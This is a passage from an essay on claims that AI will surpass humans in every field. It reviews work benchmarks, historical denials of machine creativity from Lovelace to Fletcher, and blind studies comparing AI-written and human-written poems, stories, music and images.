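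Small errors in measuring today's weather grow so quickly that no forecaster, however intelligent, could give a precise forecast for a day next year. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that similar limits apply to predicting the behaviour of the human brain. Where people are already near such a limit, AI can match them but can't beat them by much.

### Paid work on a computer

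The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI passes a project if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent.

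Some of that rise may come from the way the evaluators ran the test. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, they let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other new models up to $50. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for correction. Businesses can use the same methods, so the gain is still genuine. Fable 5 still failed on more than four projects in five, though newer models may have improved on its score.

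In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, and none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model whose work is two-thirds right can still save an employee time, but it can't replace her if someone else has to find and fix the errors.

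GDPx, a benchmark covering 11 valuable fields including chip design, law and finance, is harder still. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12 percent. This shows that models have a lot of room to improve, but not that they are worse than people, because human specialists might also score poorly.

Unreliability is part of what makes AI agents difficult to use at work. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time may handle the same 70 percent of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task, and then someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Most jobs require a professional to be dependable as well as capable, but ordinary benchmarks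 measure only whether the agent got the answer right.

### Physical work and the laboratory

Robots learn more slowly than programs because they have to practise in the real world. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took two decades to develop. AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer, while Waymo had to send cars onto real roads to discover what its simulations had left out. Simulations will improve, and cars can share what they learn, but factories would still have to build the robots.

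Whether robots surpass humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. A car that drives more safely than the average motorist would be very valuable, but it might still lose to a rally champion.

Laboratory biology combines physical skill with tacit knowledge, and the evidence about AI's ability in it is old by the standards of AI. In 2026, a team led by a different Hong published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, using models from mid-2025. Such a trial compares beginners who have AI with beginners who don't, so it can't show whether AI is as good as a professional biologist. Even an AI that gives excellent advice may have no physical means of carrying it out.

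### What "every field" demands

A single lasting exception would make Musk's claim false as he wrote it. Suppose there were 50 fields, and AI had a 95 percent chance of surpassing humans in each by the end of 2028. If the chances were independent, the probability of AI surpassing humans in all 50 would be only about 8 percent. They aren't independent, because the same models are used in many fields and a breakthrough in one could help in others, so the true probability would be higher. But it could not exceed the probability for the field where AI is least likely to surpass humans, which probably involves physical work.

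Some exceptions would be trivial. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, but that is a poor reason to reject the singularity thesis. Other exceptions depend on what we want from people. A patient may want a human nurse even if a machine is better at the work, and a court's judgment binds people because of the judge's authority as well as the quality of the reasoning. AI could become more skilled than people at these jobs and still be unable to replace them.

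A more modest claim is that AI will soon outperform professionals at most paid cognitive work. Slow robots, scarce factories and a handful of exceptions wouldn't refute this claim. Wang's argument supports it better than it supports Musk's claim, since much office work involves no experiments and companies can record much of the know-how. Results from the Remote Labor Index and Epoch show that it wasn't yet true of the models they tested in 2026. For it to become true by the end of 2028, models would have to pass most of the index's freelance projects, up from a sixth, and also learn to do work the index leaves out, such as dealing directly with clients.

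## Predictions that machines would never create

If machines are to surpass people in every field, they will have to do so in music, painting and fiction as well. Sceptics have denied since the nineteenth century that machines can create, but several of the best-known denials are narrower than their reputation, and they don't all deny the same thing. "A machine cannot create" can mean any of these:

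1. It cannot produce the work at all, such as a poem that scans or a story with a plot.
2. It can produce the work, but not good work.
3. It cannot originate the work, because the ideas come from the people who instructed it.
4. It cannot create from felt experience. It might write an elegy, but it would have no grief to express.

A machine-written poem refutes the claim that machines would never write one. A good poem refutes the claim that they would never write well, provided people agree on who should judge it. No poem can by itself refute the claims that machines would never be original or never feel. A machine could produce the same fourteen lines by finding the idea or by copying them, so a test of originality has to look at how the machine made them. A moving text about grief is also poor evidence of feeling if the machine learned to write it from the words of grieving people.

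### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

In the 1830s, Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the engine, with long notes of her own. In Note G, which Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes at length, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reproduces Note G from the first printing, shows that she wrote this to guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers.

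In *Notes by the Translator*, Ada Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. She was describing one machine in the present tense, and the passage doesn't contain the word "never". Lovelace, the most famous sceptic about machine creativity, was also one of the first people to expect machine-made music. She thought that if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form the engine could work on, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity or extent".

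In 1887, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made the broader claim that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative" and "cannot find its own problems" (quoted in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*). His claim is easier to test than Lovelace's remark, because it is often possible to find out who chose a problem. By Peirce's standard, an AI agent that does all the engineering for an experiment still lacks initiative if a person decided what to investigate.

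Lovelace's sentence entered the modern debate through the physicist Douglas Hartree, who objected when newspapers called computers "electronic brains". Gonçalves shows in *Can machines think?* that Alan Turing began to discuss her by name only after Hartree quoted her in a 1949 book. Hartree believed that the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. But he added that her remark didn't rule out a future machine that could learn, a possibility he called "stimulating and exciting".

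### Jefferson's sonnet

On 9 June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said that nobody could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

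Jefferson's "not until" sets a condition for calling a machine the equal of a brain. He flatly denied that a machine could feel, but he thought it would be easy to build one that merely signalled emotion. A touching sonnet from a computer would therefore not have proved him wrong, though his remark is easy to misremember as a prediction that no computer would write one.

He did make one claim that could be tested by observing behaviour. He said an engineer could build a mechanical tortoise that fooled human onlookers, but another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He expected that a good enough judge would recognise a machine because it lacked an animal's hormones and emotions.

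The next day, *The Times* reported the lecture and asked Turing, then working on the Manchester computer, for a reply. He said he saw no reason to keep machines out of any field "normally covered by the human intellect", and thought they might eventually compete there as equals. This is close to Elon Musk's claim about all fields, but without a date. Turing added that he wouldn't even draw the line at sonnets, though he called the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. Gonçalves also quotes a *British Medical Journal* editorial that doubted that he was serious. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, credit Jefferson's published lecture with inspiring Turing's famous paper in response.

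### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered both Jefferson and Lovelace. He argued that no person could meet Jefferson's demand either, if it were taken strictly. The only way to be certain that a machine feels is to be that machine, and the same is true of being certain that another person thinks. People avoid this difficulty through a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

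Turing suggested an oral examination instead. An examiner asks the writer of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The writer replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to it, the writer answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still speak of "an easy contrivance" if a machine could sustain answers like these.

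The examination is a good answer to the suspicion that the machine is merely parroting words, because it tests whether the machine understands its poem, but it doesn't test whether the machine was in love when it wrote it. The polite convention that everyone thinks is also better justified for people, because they have bodies and nervous systems like our own. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he thought he could answer his question without solving the mystery.

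Turing considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, which he worded as the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted. Another variant says that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. A critic might say that the creative act was then his and not the machine's. Turing answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. This reply is weaker than the first, because dice can also surprise people without being creative.

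Turing's best reply to Lovelace is his proposal to write a program that resembles a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine, so it would be strange to claim that it could do only what people knew how to order. Today's language models fit this description, because engineers specify how a model learns but don't write the rules by which it picks a rhyme, and wouldn't know how to. Lovelace's sentence is therefore false of language models if it means that a person must know the steps. It is true of them if it means only that a person set the process going, but in that sense it is also true of a student writing an essay that a teacher assigned.

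Turing listed other things that people said machines would never do, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people had generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, each served one narrow purpose and had very little storage. He conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but gave no date.

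### Dreyfus and Hofstadter

AI researchers soon promised creative machines. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people consider the start of the field, listed creativity among its aims. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that intelligent behaviour depends on a body, needs and a feel for the situation, and that programmers could not reduce these to explicit rules. The book is about intelligence in general, not art, and its argument is strongest against the AI of its time, which relied on such rules. The argument does not support the title's claim about all computers. Language models learn to write stories from examples, so a good story from one is little evidence of whether a programmer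 could have written down the rules of storytelling.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that programs could not yet play even amateur chess. This has been misremembered as a prediction that no computer would ever beat a person at chess. A program beat him two years later, but that didn't contradict his claim, which was about the programs of 1965.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought that any program this good would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

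On music, Hofstadter was more cautious. He asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music and answered "Yes, but not soon". He thought that because music expresses emotion, a program would first need emotions as complex as a person's, which it would have to get by living in the world. Until then, it could produce only shallow imitations. Jefferson had wanted a machine to have feelings as well as write a sonnet, whereas Hofstadter thought a program could not write good music without them. His view could therefore be proved wrong if an unfeeling program wrote something beautiful.

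Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, reports that Hofstadter had believed traditional AI techniques could never compose music of human quality. He changed his mind after playing through some new "Chopin mazurkas", a genre he knew well, composed by Emmy, a program that the composer David Cope had built to write music in the styles of Bach, Chopin and others. Nobody supposed that Emmy had emotions, but a defender of the old view could argue that the feeling in the music was Chopin's, because Cope had supplied the program with musical features from Chopin's work. The same argument could be made about language models, which learn from what people have written.

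### New to whom, and new in what way

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. She calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person or program that has it. It is also H-creative if nobody in history has had it before. A known theorem that a child works out alone is P-creative but not H-creative.

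Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In *Macbeth*, sleep is someone who knits up a torn sleeve.
- Exploring an accepted style or theory to find what its rules allow. Most of what professional artists and scientists do is of this kind.
- Transforming the style by changing one of its rules. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

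Programs had done best at exploring. AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, produced colour schemes that Cohen said he wouldn't have had the courage to use. He called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. The BACON programs rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. The laws were new to the programs, but scientists had already discovered them. The programmers had also programmed BACON to look for simple mathematical relationships, whereas the original scientists had to think of doing so themselves.

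Transformation was harder to judge. Karl Sims wrote a program that randomly altered its own image-making rules while a person chose which pictures to keep. The new images could look nothing like their predecessors, but the program changed too much to sustain any style for long. In a hardware experiment at Sussex, an evolutionary program meant to produce an oscillator instead produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor.

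Boden thought combining ideas would be the hardest of the three for AI. A program can join ideas at random endlessly, but choosing the apt combinations takes the knowledge of an ordinary adult. To see why Shakespeare's image works, a reader has to know that people mend sleeves and that sleep eases worry. Her best example of a program that combined ideas was JAPE, which made punning riddles and called a strange market "a bizarre bazaar". Language models have since learned a lot of this knowledge from text, so combining may no longer be the hardest.

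In these terms, Lovelace accepted that the engine could explore a style whose rules people had given it, which could have produced music that was new to history, but she doubted that it could find new relations for itself. Michael Polanyi, who debated with Turing at Manchester in 1949, also later accepted that a machine could perform any art to the extent that people could specify its rules. At the 1949 debate, the mathematician Max Newman said that only experiments could settle whether a machine could do something "radically new". He asked whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of logical systems, which would have taken much more than following known rules.

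Jefferson's claim does not fit anywhere in Boden's scheme, because two identical sonnets are equally novel whether or not their authors felt anything. Boden considers whether a computer could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question that cannot be answered for now.

Even the claim that machines would never create good work is hard to refute if people won't judge the work. Some listeners refused to hear music by David Cope's program Emmy because a computer had composed it, and others treated it as computer output that Cope could reproduce without limit. In 2005, Cope destroyed Emmy's database, partly so that the program, like a mortal composer, would leave a finite body of work.

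### Creative jobs as a safe category

In the 2013 economics paper *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. They named "creative intelligence" as one of three bottlenecks, abilities that computers lacked and were unlikely to acquire in the next couple of decades. The others were social intelligence and the perception and handling of objects.

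Osborne explained his reasons in a collection of opinions in the Deccan Herald. He said an algorithm can easily turn out an endless series of paintings, but it is hard to teach it the difference between "the emotionally powerful and the dreck". He added that combining ideas from many sources is also hard to automate, a point Boden made too. Osborne granted that machines could produce creative work, but denied that they would do it well "any time soon".

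*Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), a report by Hasan Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne for the British innovation foundation Nesta, applied this approach to creative jobs. According to Osborne, it found that almost 90 percent of them were at low or no risk of automation in both Britain and the United States. Much of this result comes from the original assumption rather than from independent evidence. Frey and Osborne had trained their model on experts' judgements of which occupations computers could take over. They had also described each job by features such as originality, chosen because they expected these features to resist automation. Jobs that required originality were therefore likely to be rated as safe.

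The forecast is also about employment, which does not always depend on the quality of the machine's work. An illustrator may lose work to pictures that are adequate and very cheap, while a novelist may keep her readers even if a machine writes as well as she does.

In the same collection, Cope defined creativity as an association between two ideas that seems unreasonable but works. He said his programs could write only "uncreative short stories" at the time. Within two to three years, he expected them to write 100,000-word novels in about half an hour, and he thought most people would consider them creative. The critic Erica Wagner's instinct was that computers could not be creative, but she recalled that most people had once thought nobody would ever fly, and concluded that she didn't know.

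### Fletcher's "never, never"

Angus Fletcher, a literary scholar who had earlier spent four years in a neurophysiology laboratory, argued in *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels* (2021) that computers think in equations of the form "A equals Z", which can express correlation but not causation. Brains, he said, can think that A causes Z because neurons fire in only one direction. Since a story depends on one event causing another, he concluded that computers could never create one.

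According to an essay in Nautilus, computers can't write even "the clumsiest fairytale" and cannot read or write literature at all, "and they never, never will". The essay's title makes only the narrower claim that they will never write good novels. A longer version in the journal *Narrative* has "A Logical Proof" in its subtitle, though the blog New Savanna (2022) notes that only the last third of that version has much about computers.

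The proof has a gap. Logic gates in a computer chip, like neurons, carry signals one way, since a gate's input controls its output and not the reverse. A program can also represent that one event causes another. Fletcher believes that the brain is mechanical but, as a later Nautilus article puts it, doesn't operate like a computer. Even if that is right, a different mechanism can give the same kind of result. Turing had made this point about analogue machines, which might give a slightly different value for pi each time. A digital computer could imitate one by choosing at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

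If "write" means "produce", Fletcher's claim about fairytales is now false, because language models produce them on request. He could answer that the result isn't literature unless it comes from causal thought. But then his claim would no longer be about what computers can produce, and no fairytale could count against it, however good.

He also believed that computers able to write literature would be the most powerful beings in the history of Earth. In a passage that Jerz (2021) reprinted, he reasoned that the ability to write literature also lets people invent the future, as when H. G. Wells's fiction inspired Robert Goddard to build a liquid-fuelled rocket. Language models now write simple stories but have not shown inventive powers on that scale, so the two abilities must be at least partly separate.

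In *What the Rise of AI Means for Narrative Studies*, Chun (2022) answered Fletcher in the same journal a year later, calling AI's role in the field a question "not of if but of when". More recently, an essay for The Booker Prizes set out the case that AI will take only a few seconds to write novels as compelling as people's, and that novelists will become obsolete, as typists did, though the essayist wasn't sure whether to believe it.

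The table lists what each sceptic said machines could not do, or would not do soon, and what could settle the matter.

| Author | Date | Claim denied | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | 1843 | The Analytical Engine can originate something | A record of how the engine reached a result and how much of it people had specified |
| Peirce | 1887 | A reasoning machine can find its own problems | A case in which no person chose the problem |
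| Jefferson | 1949 | A machine can create because of what it feels | An accepted test for feeling in machines, which doesn't exist |
| Dreyfus | 1972 | Explicit rules can reproduce human intelligence | A rule-based program that copes with open-ended everyday situations |
| Hofstadter, on chess | 1979 | A program that only plays chess can beat anyone | Matches against the best players, which Deep Blue won in 1997 |
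| Hofstadter, on music | 1979 | A program without human-like emotions can write beautiful music | Listeners' verdicts on music by such a program |
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Computers will soon be able to do highly creative work | Whether computers do such work to a professional standard by the early 2030s |
| Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, for Nesta | 2015 | Most creative jobs are at high risk of automation | Employment records for those jobs |
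| Fletcher, in his title | 2021 | Computers will write good novels | A computer-written novel that experienced readers judge to be good |
| Fletcher, in his text | 2021 | Computers will read or write any literature | For writing, one simple story; for reading, sound answers about an unfamiliar one |

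## What tests of machine-made art and writing show

Researchers usually test machine-made art by hiding who made each work and asking people which work they prefer, or which one a person made. The answers can differ, because people also write dull songs and a dull machine-made song can therefore pass for human. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that tests asking which work a person made confuse passing for human with artistic success.

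At a concert at the University of Oregon in 1997, the audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program Emmy, also known as EMI, for real Bach. They also heard a piece by Bach and one by a music professor imitating him. BBVA OpenMind explains that Emmy searched for patterns that recurred in at least two works by a composer, put them into a new piece, and filled the gaps using statistics from the same works.

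Programs did worse at writing. In 2016, Dartmouth College held a contest for programs that made dance music, short stories or sonnets. According to Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?*, 39 percent of the audience thought a person had made the winning music. Only one of the three story judges mistook a program's story for a person's, and only once. Nobody mistook a program's sonnet for a person's. Only eight music programs, three story programs and two sonnet programs entered the contest.

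By 2024, ordinary readers could no longer tell AI-written poems from human ones. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, gave each of 1,634 people five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. People correctly identified whether a poem was by the poet or ChatGPT 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

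In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis finds the same poems easy to tell apart. He sets aside one AI poem that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 AI poems, 42 were in four-line stanzas, nearly all with simple rhymes. A rule based only on stanza and rhyme sorts about 88 percent of the human and AI poems correctly. The readers evidently didn't know what to look for, and 90 percent read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think the readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence, and liked the AI poems partly because those were easier to understand.

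### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

A stronger test would use judges who know the art. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer or model received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

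The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. For some pairs, they chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

In the first comparison, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro used only the instructions and samples. For the second, the researchers made a separate model for each of 30 living authors by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on that author's complete works. The table shows how often judges chose the AI's passage.

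| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The odds ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' verdicts on style is the fine-tuned AI's odds of winning divided by the human's odds. It corresponds to the AI winning 74 percent of comparisons, not to its being chosen eight times as often as the human. Converting the other odds ratios in the same way gives the figures for prompted AI.

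Fine-tuning changed the result because it taught the model to turn an outline into one author's prose. The researchers cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They kept the original passages used in the test out of the training data. A prompted model is given a few samples but tends to keep its usual voice, which the novelist Vauhini Vara calls "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

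Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the more the trained writers disliked it. This link almost disappeared after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of quirks such as clichés, but their analysis only partly supports this. Clichés accounted for 16 percent of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices, and all three measured features together accounted for about 25 percent, so most of what the writers disliked is still unidentified.

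The experiment is good evidence that AI can write short literary prose that experts admire, and its models are much older than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. However, it tested imitation. The human writers wrote in someone else's voice for $75 a passage, and nobody had to think of a subject. A fine-tuned model beat promising young writers at writing like the best authors, but Han Kang and Salman Rushdie weren't competing, so the result doesn't show that it can write as well as the best authors.

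### Expert and general readers

Trained writers and general readers wanted different things from a passage. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analysed the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, characters' inner lives, and whether images and sentence structure served the meaning.

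General readers also barely agreed with one another about the quality of passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 in the prompted comparison, while the trained writers scored 0.41. The trained writers' score rose to 0.67 in the fine-tuned comparison, so chance alone does not explain their preference for the AI there.

Which judges matter depends on the claim. General readers buy most books, so their preferences are the better guide to whether novelists will lose sales. But people who rarely read poetry, like most of Porter and Machery's readers, are poor judges of whether AI has surpassed the best poets. Davis thinks it can be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, but he considers Walt Whitman's poem incomparably better than the AI's imitation.

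Familiarity with AI is another kind of expertise. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which untrained readers couldn't recognise text by GPT-3, an early language model, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55 percent. But people who used language models for writing every day identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy. Readers who mistake an AI text for human writing today may therefore recognise it once they have read many like it.

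### What readers believe about the author

Readers mark a work down when they think a machine made it. In a second experiment by Porter and Machery, which Nature Asia summarises, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who believed AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever the real author was. People who knew nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI's.

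Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found the same pattern in fiction. *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*, in The Indian Express, reports that they ran three experiments with 2,587 Americans, using three stories from literary journals and three similar ones by ChatGPT. In one experiment, readers rated the AI's stories as better and more absorbing, but also gave higher ratings to any story labelled as human. In the other two, readers tried to pick the human story from a pair and succeeded 39.4 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. The lower figure is well below chance, so those readers noticed some difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

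A blind test prevents this bias, but it also hides a work's origin, which many people value. BBVA OpenMind's article argues that a joke is just as funny if a computer wrote it, whereas people looking at a painting also care about how it came to exist. If part of an elegy's value is that someone meant it, a reader who likes it less after learning that a machine wrote it isn't making a mistake. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many were no longer confident that they could tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to see the purpose of writing as its process and intention rather than its quality.

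Outside experiments, readers can often only suspect that a text was written by AI. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that in 2026 people online accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection program supported the accusation, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

### Who chooses the works

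If someone generates 50 poems with an AI and enters the best one, the test measures that person's selection as well as the AI's writing. Porter and Machery avoided this by using the first five poems ChatGPT wrote in each poet's style, regardless of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues had each fine-tuned model write only one passage.

The choice of human works matters just as much. More than 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz in 2026, and 54 percent preferred the AI's passages. But the blogger mleddy points out in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that Claude chose the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of the human passages weren't especially good. An AI that chooses the human passages could win more often by choosing weak ones, or ones it can easily rewrite.

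The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence recruited award-winning authors for a test on his blog. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes the test, which used eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by the authors. The 964 voters preferred the AI's stories overall. An average over four authors can hide a very good one, and readers can't check for this because Lawrence (2025) kept the individual scores private so that each author could believe they had written the story that came second.

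Results for music depend on how researchers pair the songs. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard one human song and one AI song. They did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but could tell which was which when the two songs were very similar. A likely reason is that random pairs differ in so many ways that small signs of AI, such as synthetic-sounding vocals, are hard to notice. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), the question was "Which song sounds more realistic?", and songs from several AI systems ranked above human songs. Neither experiment had people judge which song was better.

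The evidence on images has the same weakness. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, people couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they liked the AI images more. They might have preferred the human images if the researchers had selected different ones.

### Longer works

Nearly all of these texts take a few minutes to read. A novelist also has to develop characters, remember what each of them knows, and prepare an ending hundreds of pages ahead. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't yet do this without human help, though they expected that to change.

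The closest thing to a blind trial of long AI texts is a test of translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) had keen readers of fiction compare human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels. When they compared the texts piece by piece, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements, or 68 percent. When they read the excerpts through, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which could easily be chance. They also struggled to tell which translation was the AI's. AI prose can evidently hold a reader's attention for 8,000 words, but the plot and characters in this test came from human novelists.

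The evidence on whole novels written by AI is mostly anecdotal. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, the journalist David Corn (2026) gave Claude a one-paragraph plot about a failed writer whose AI-written book becomes a bestseller. In a few minutes, Claude wrote a fifteen-chapter novel that Corn judged "not so bad". Corn was a single reader who knew AI had written the novel and had no human novel to compare it with, so his verdict isn't enough to refute Angus Fletcher's claim that computers will never write good novels.

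AI stories may also differ from human ones in ways that a short passage can't reveal. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 51,336 AI stories with human stories written to the same prompts. Even with the surface style removed, narrative choices were enough to tell the two apart. Fine-tuning could therefore remove a model's clichés and still leave its plots recognisable. Being recognisable doesn't make a story worse, but thousands of stories with the same habits would be a problem.

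### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9 percent. Before they began, all the writers had taken a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. High scorers gained almost nothing from the ideas. Among low scorers, five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 10.7 percent and for how well written the story was by up to 26.6 percent, which put them level with the high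 scorers.

Doshi and Hauser also used a language model to convert each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Stories by people with access to AI ideas were more similar to each other. The difference was modest, about a tenth of the full range among the unaided stories. Using AI improved each writer's work but reduced the variety of the collection as a whole.

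Later work mostly supports this. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, a 2026 comparison, describes the same pattern, in which single works score highly but vary little from one another. Texts that AI writes alone are also uniform. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a study in which Walsh and others compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by humans. The GPT poems tended to use rhyme, four-line stanzas and a narrow vocabulary, much as Davis found in his smaller set.

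Developers can probably reduce some of this sameness. AI stories often reuse the same character names, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tests ways to vary them. In a blind comparison of 44 pairs of stories, three readers showed no significant preference against stories that used the main method. The sample was tiny, and one reader was the paper's first author. Varying names is also much easier than varying plots. Fine-tuning gives each model a more distinctive voice, but so far that voice has been an existing author's.

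The sameness of AI work matters for the claim that AI will surpass the best artists. Suppose that judges score a thousand human stories and a thousand AI stories out of 100. The human scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The AI scores average 60 but vary less, with a standard deviation of 5. If both sets follow a bell curve, the AI story scores higher in about 74 percent of random pairs. Yet the best human story scores about 99 and the best AI story about 76, and roughly 40 human stories score higher than any AI story.

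These scores are invented, but they show that an AI can win most comparisons without producing the best work. Doshi and Hauser's result is consistent with this, since AI ideas improved the weakest stories but not the strongest. It doesn't prove the point, because their writers were ordinary people using a few sentences from GPT-4. The composer Palle Dahlstedt raised a more general objection in Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative*, arguing that AI trained on existing works converges towards what is typical, while creativity should move away from it. Fine-tuning answers part of this objection by pulling a model away from the average of all writing. But it pulls the model towards one author's past work, and a great author's next book may differ from that work.

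### Which denials survive

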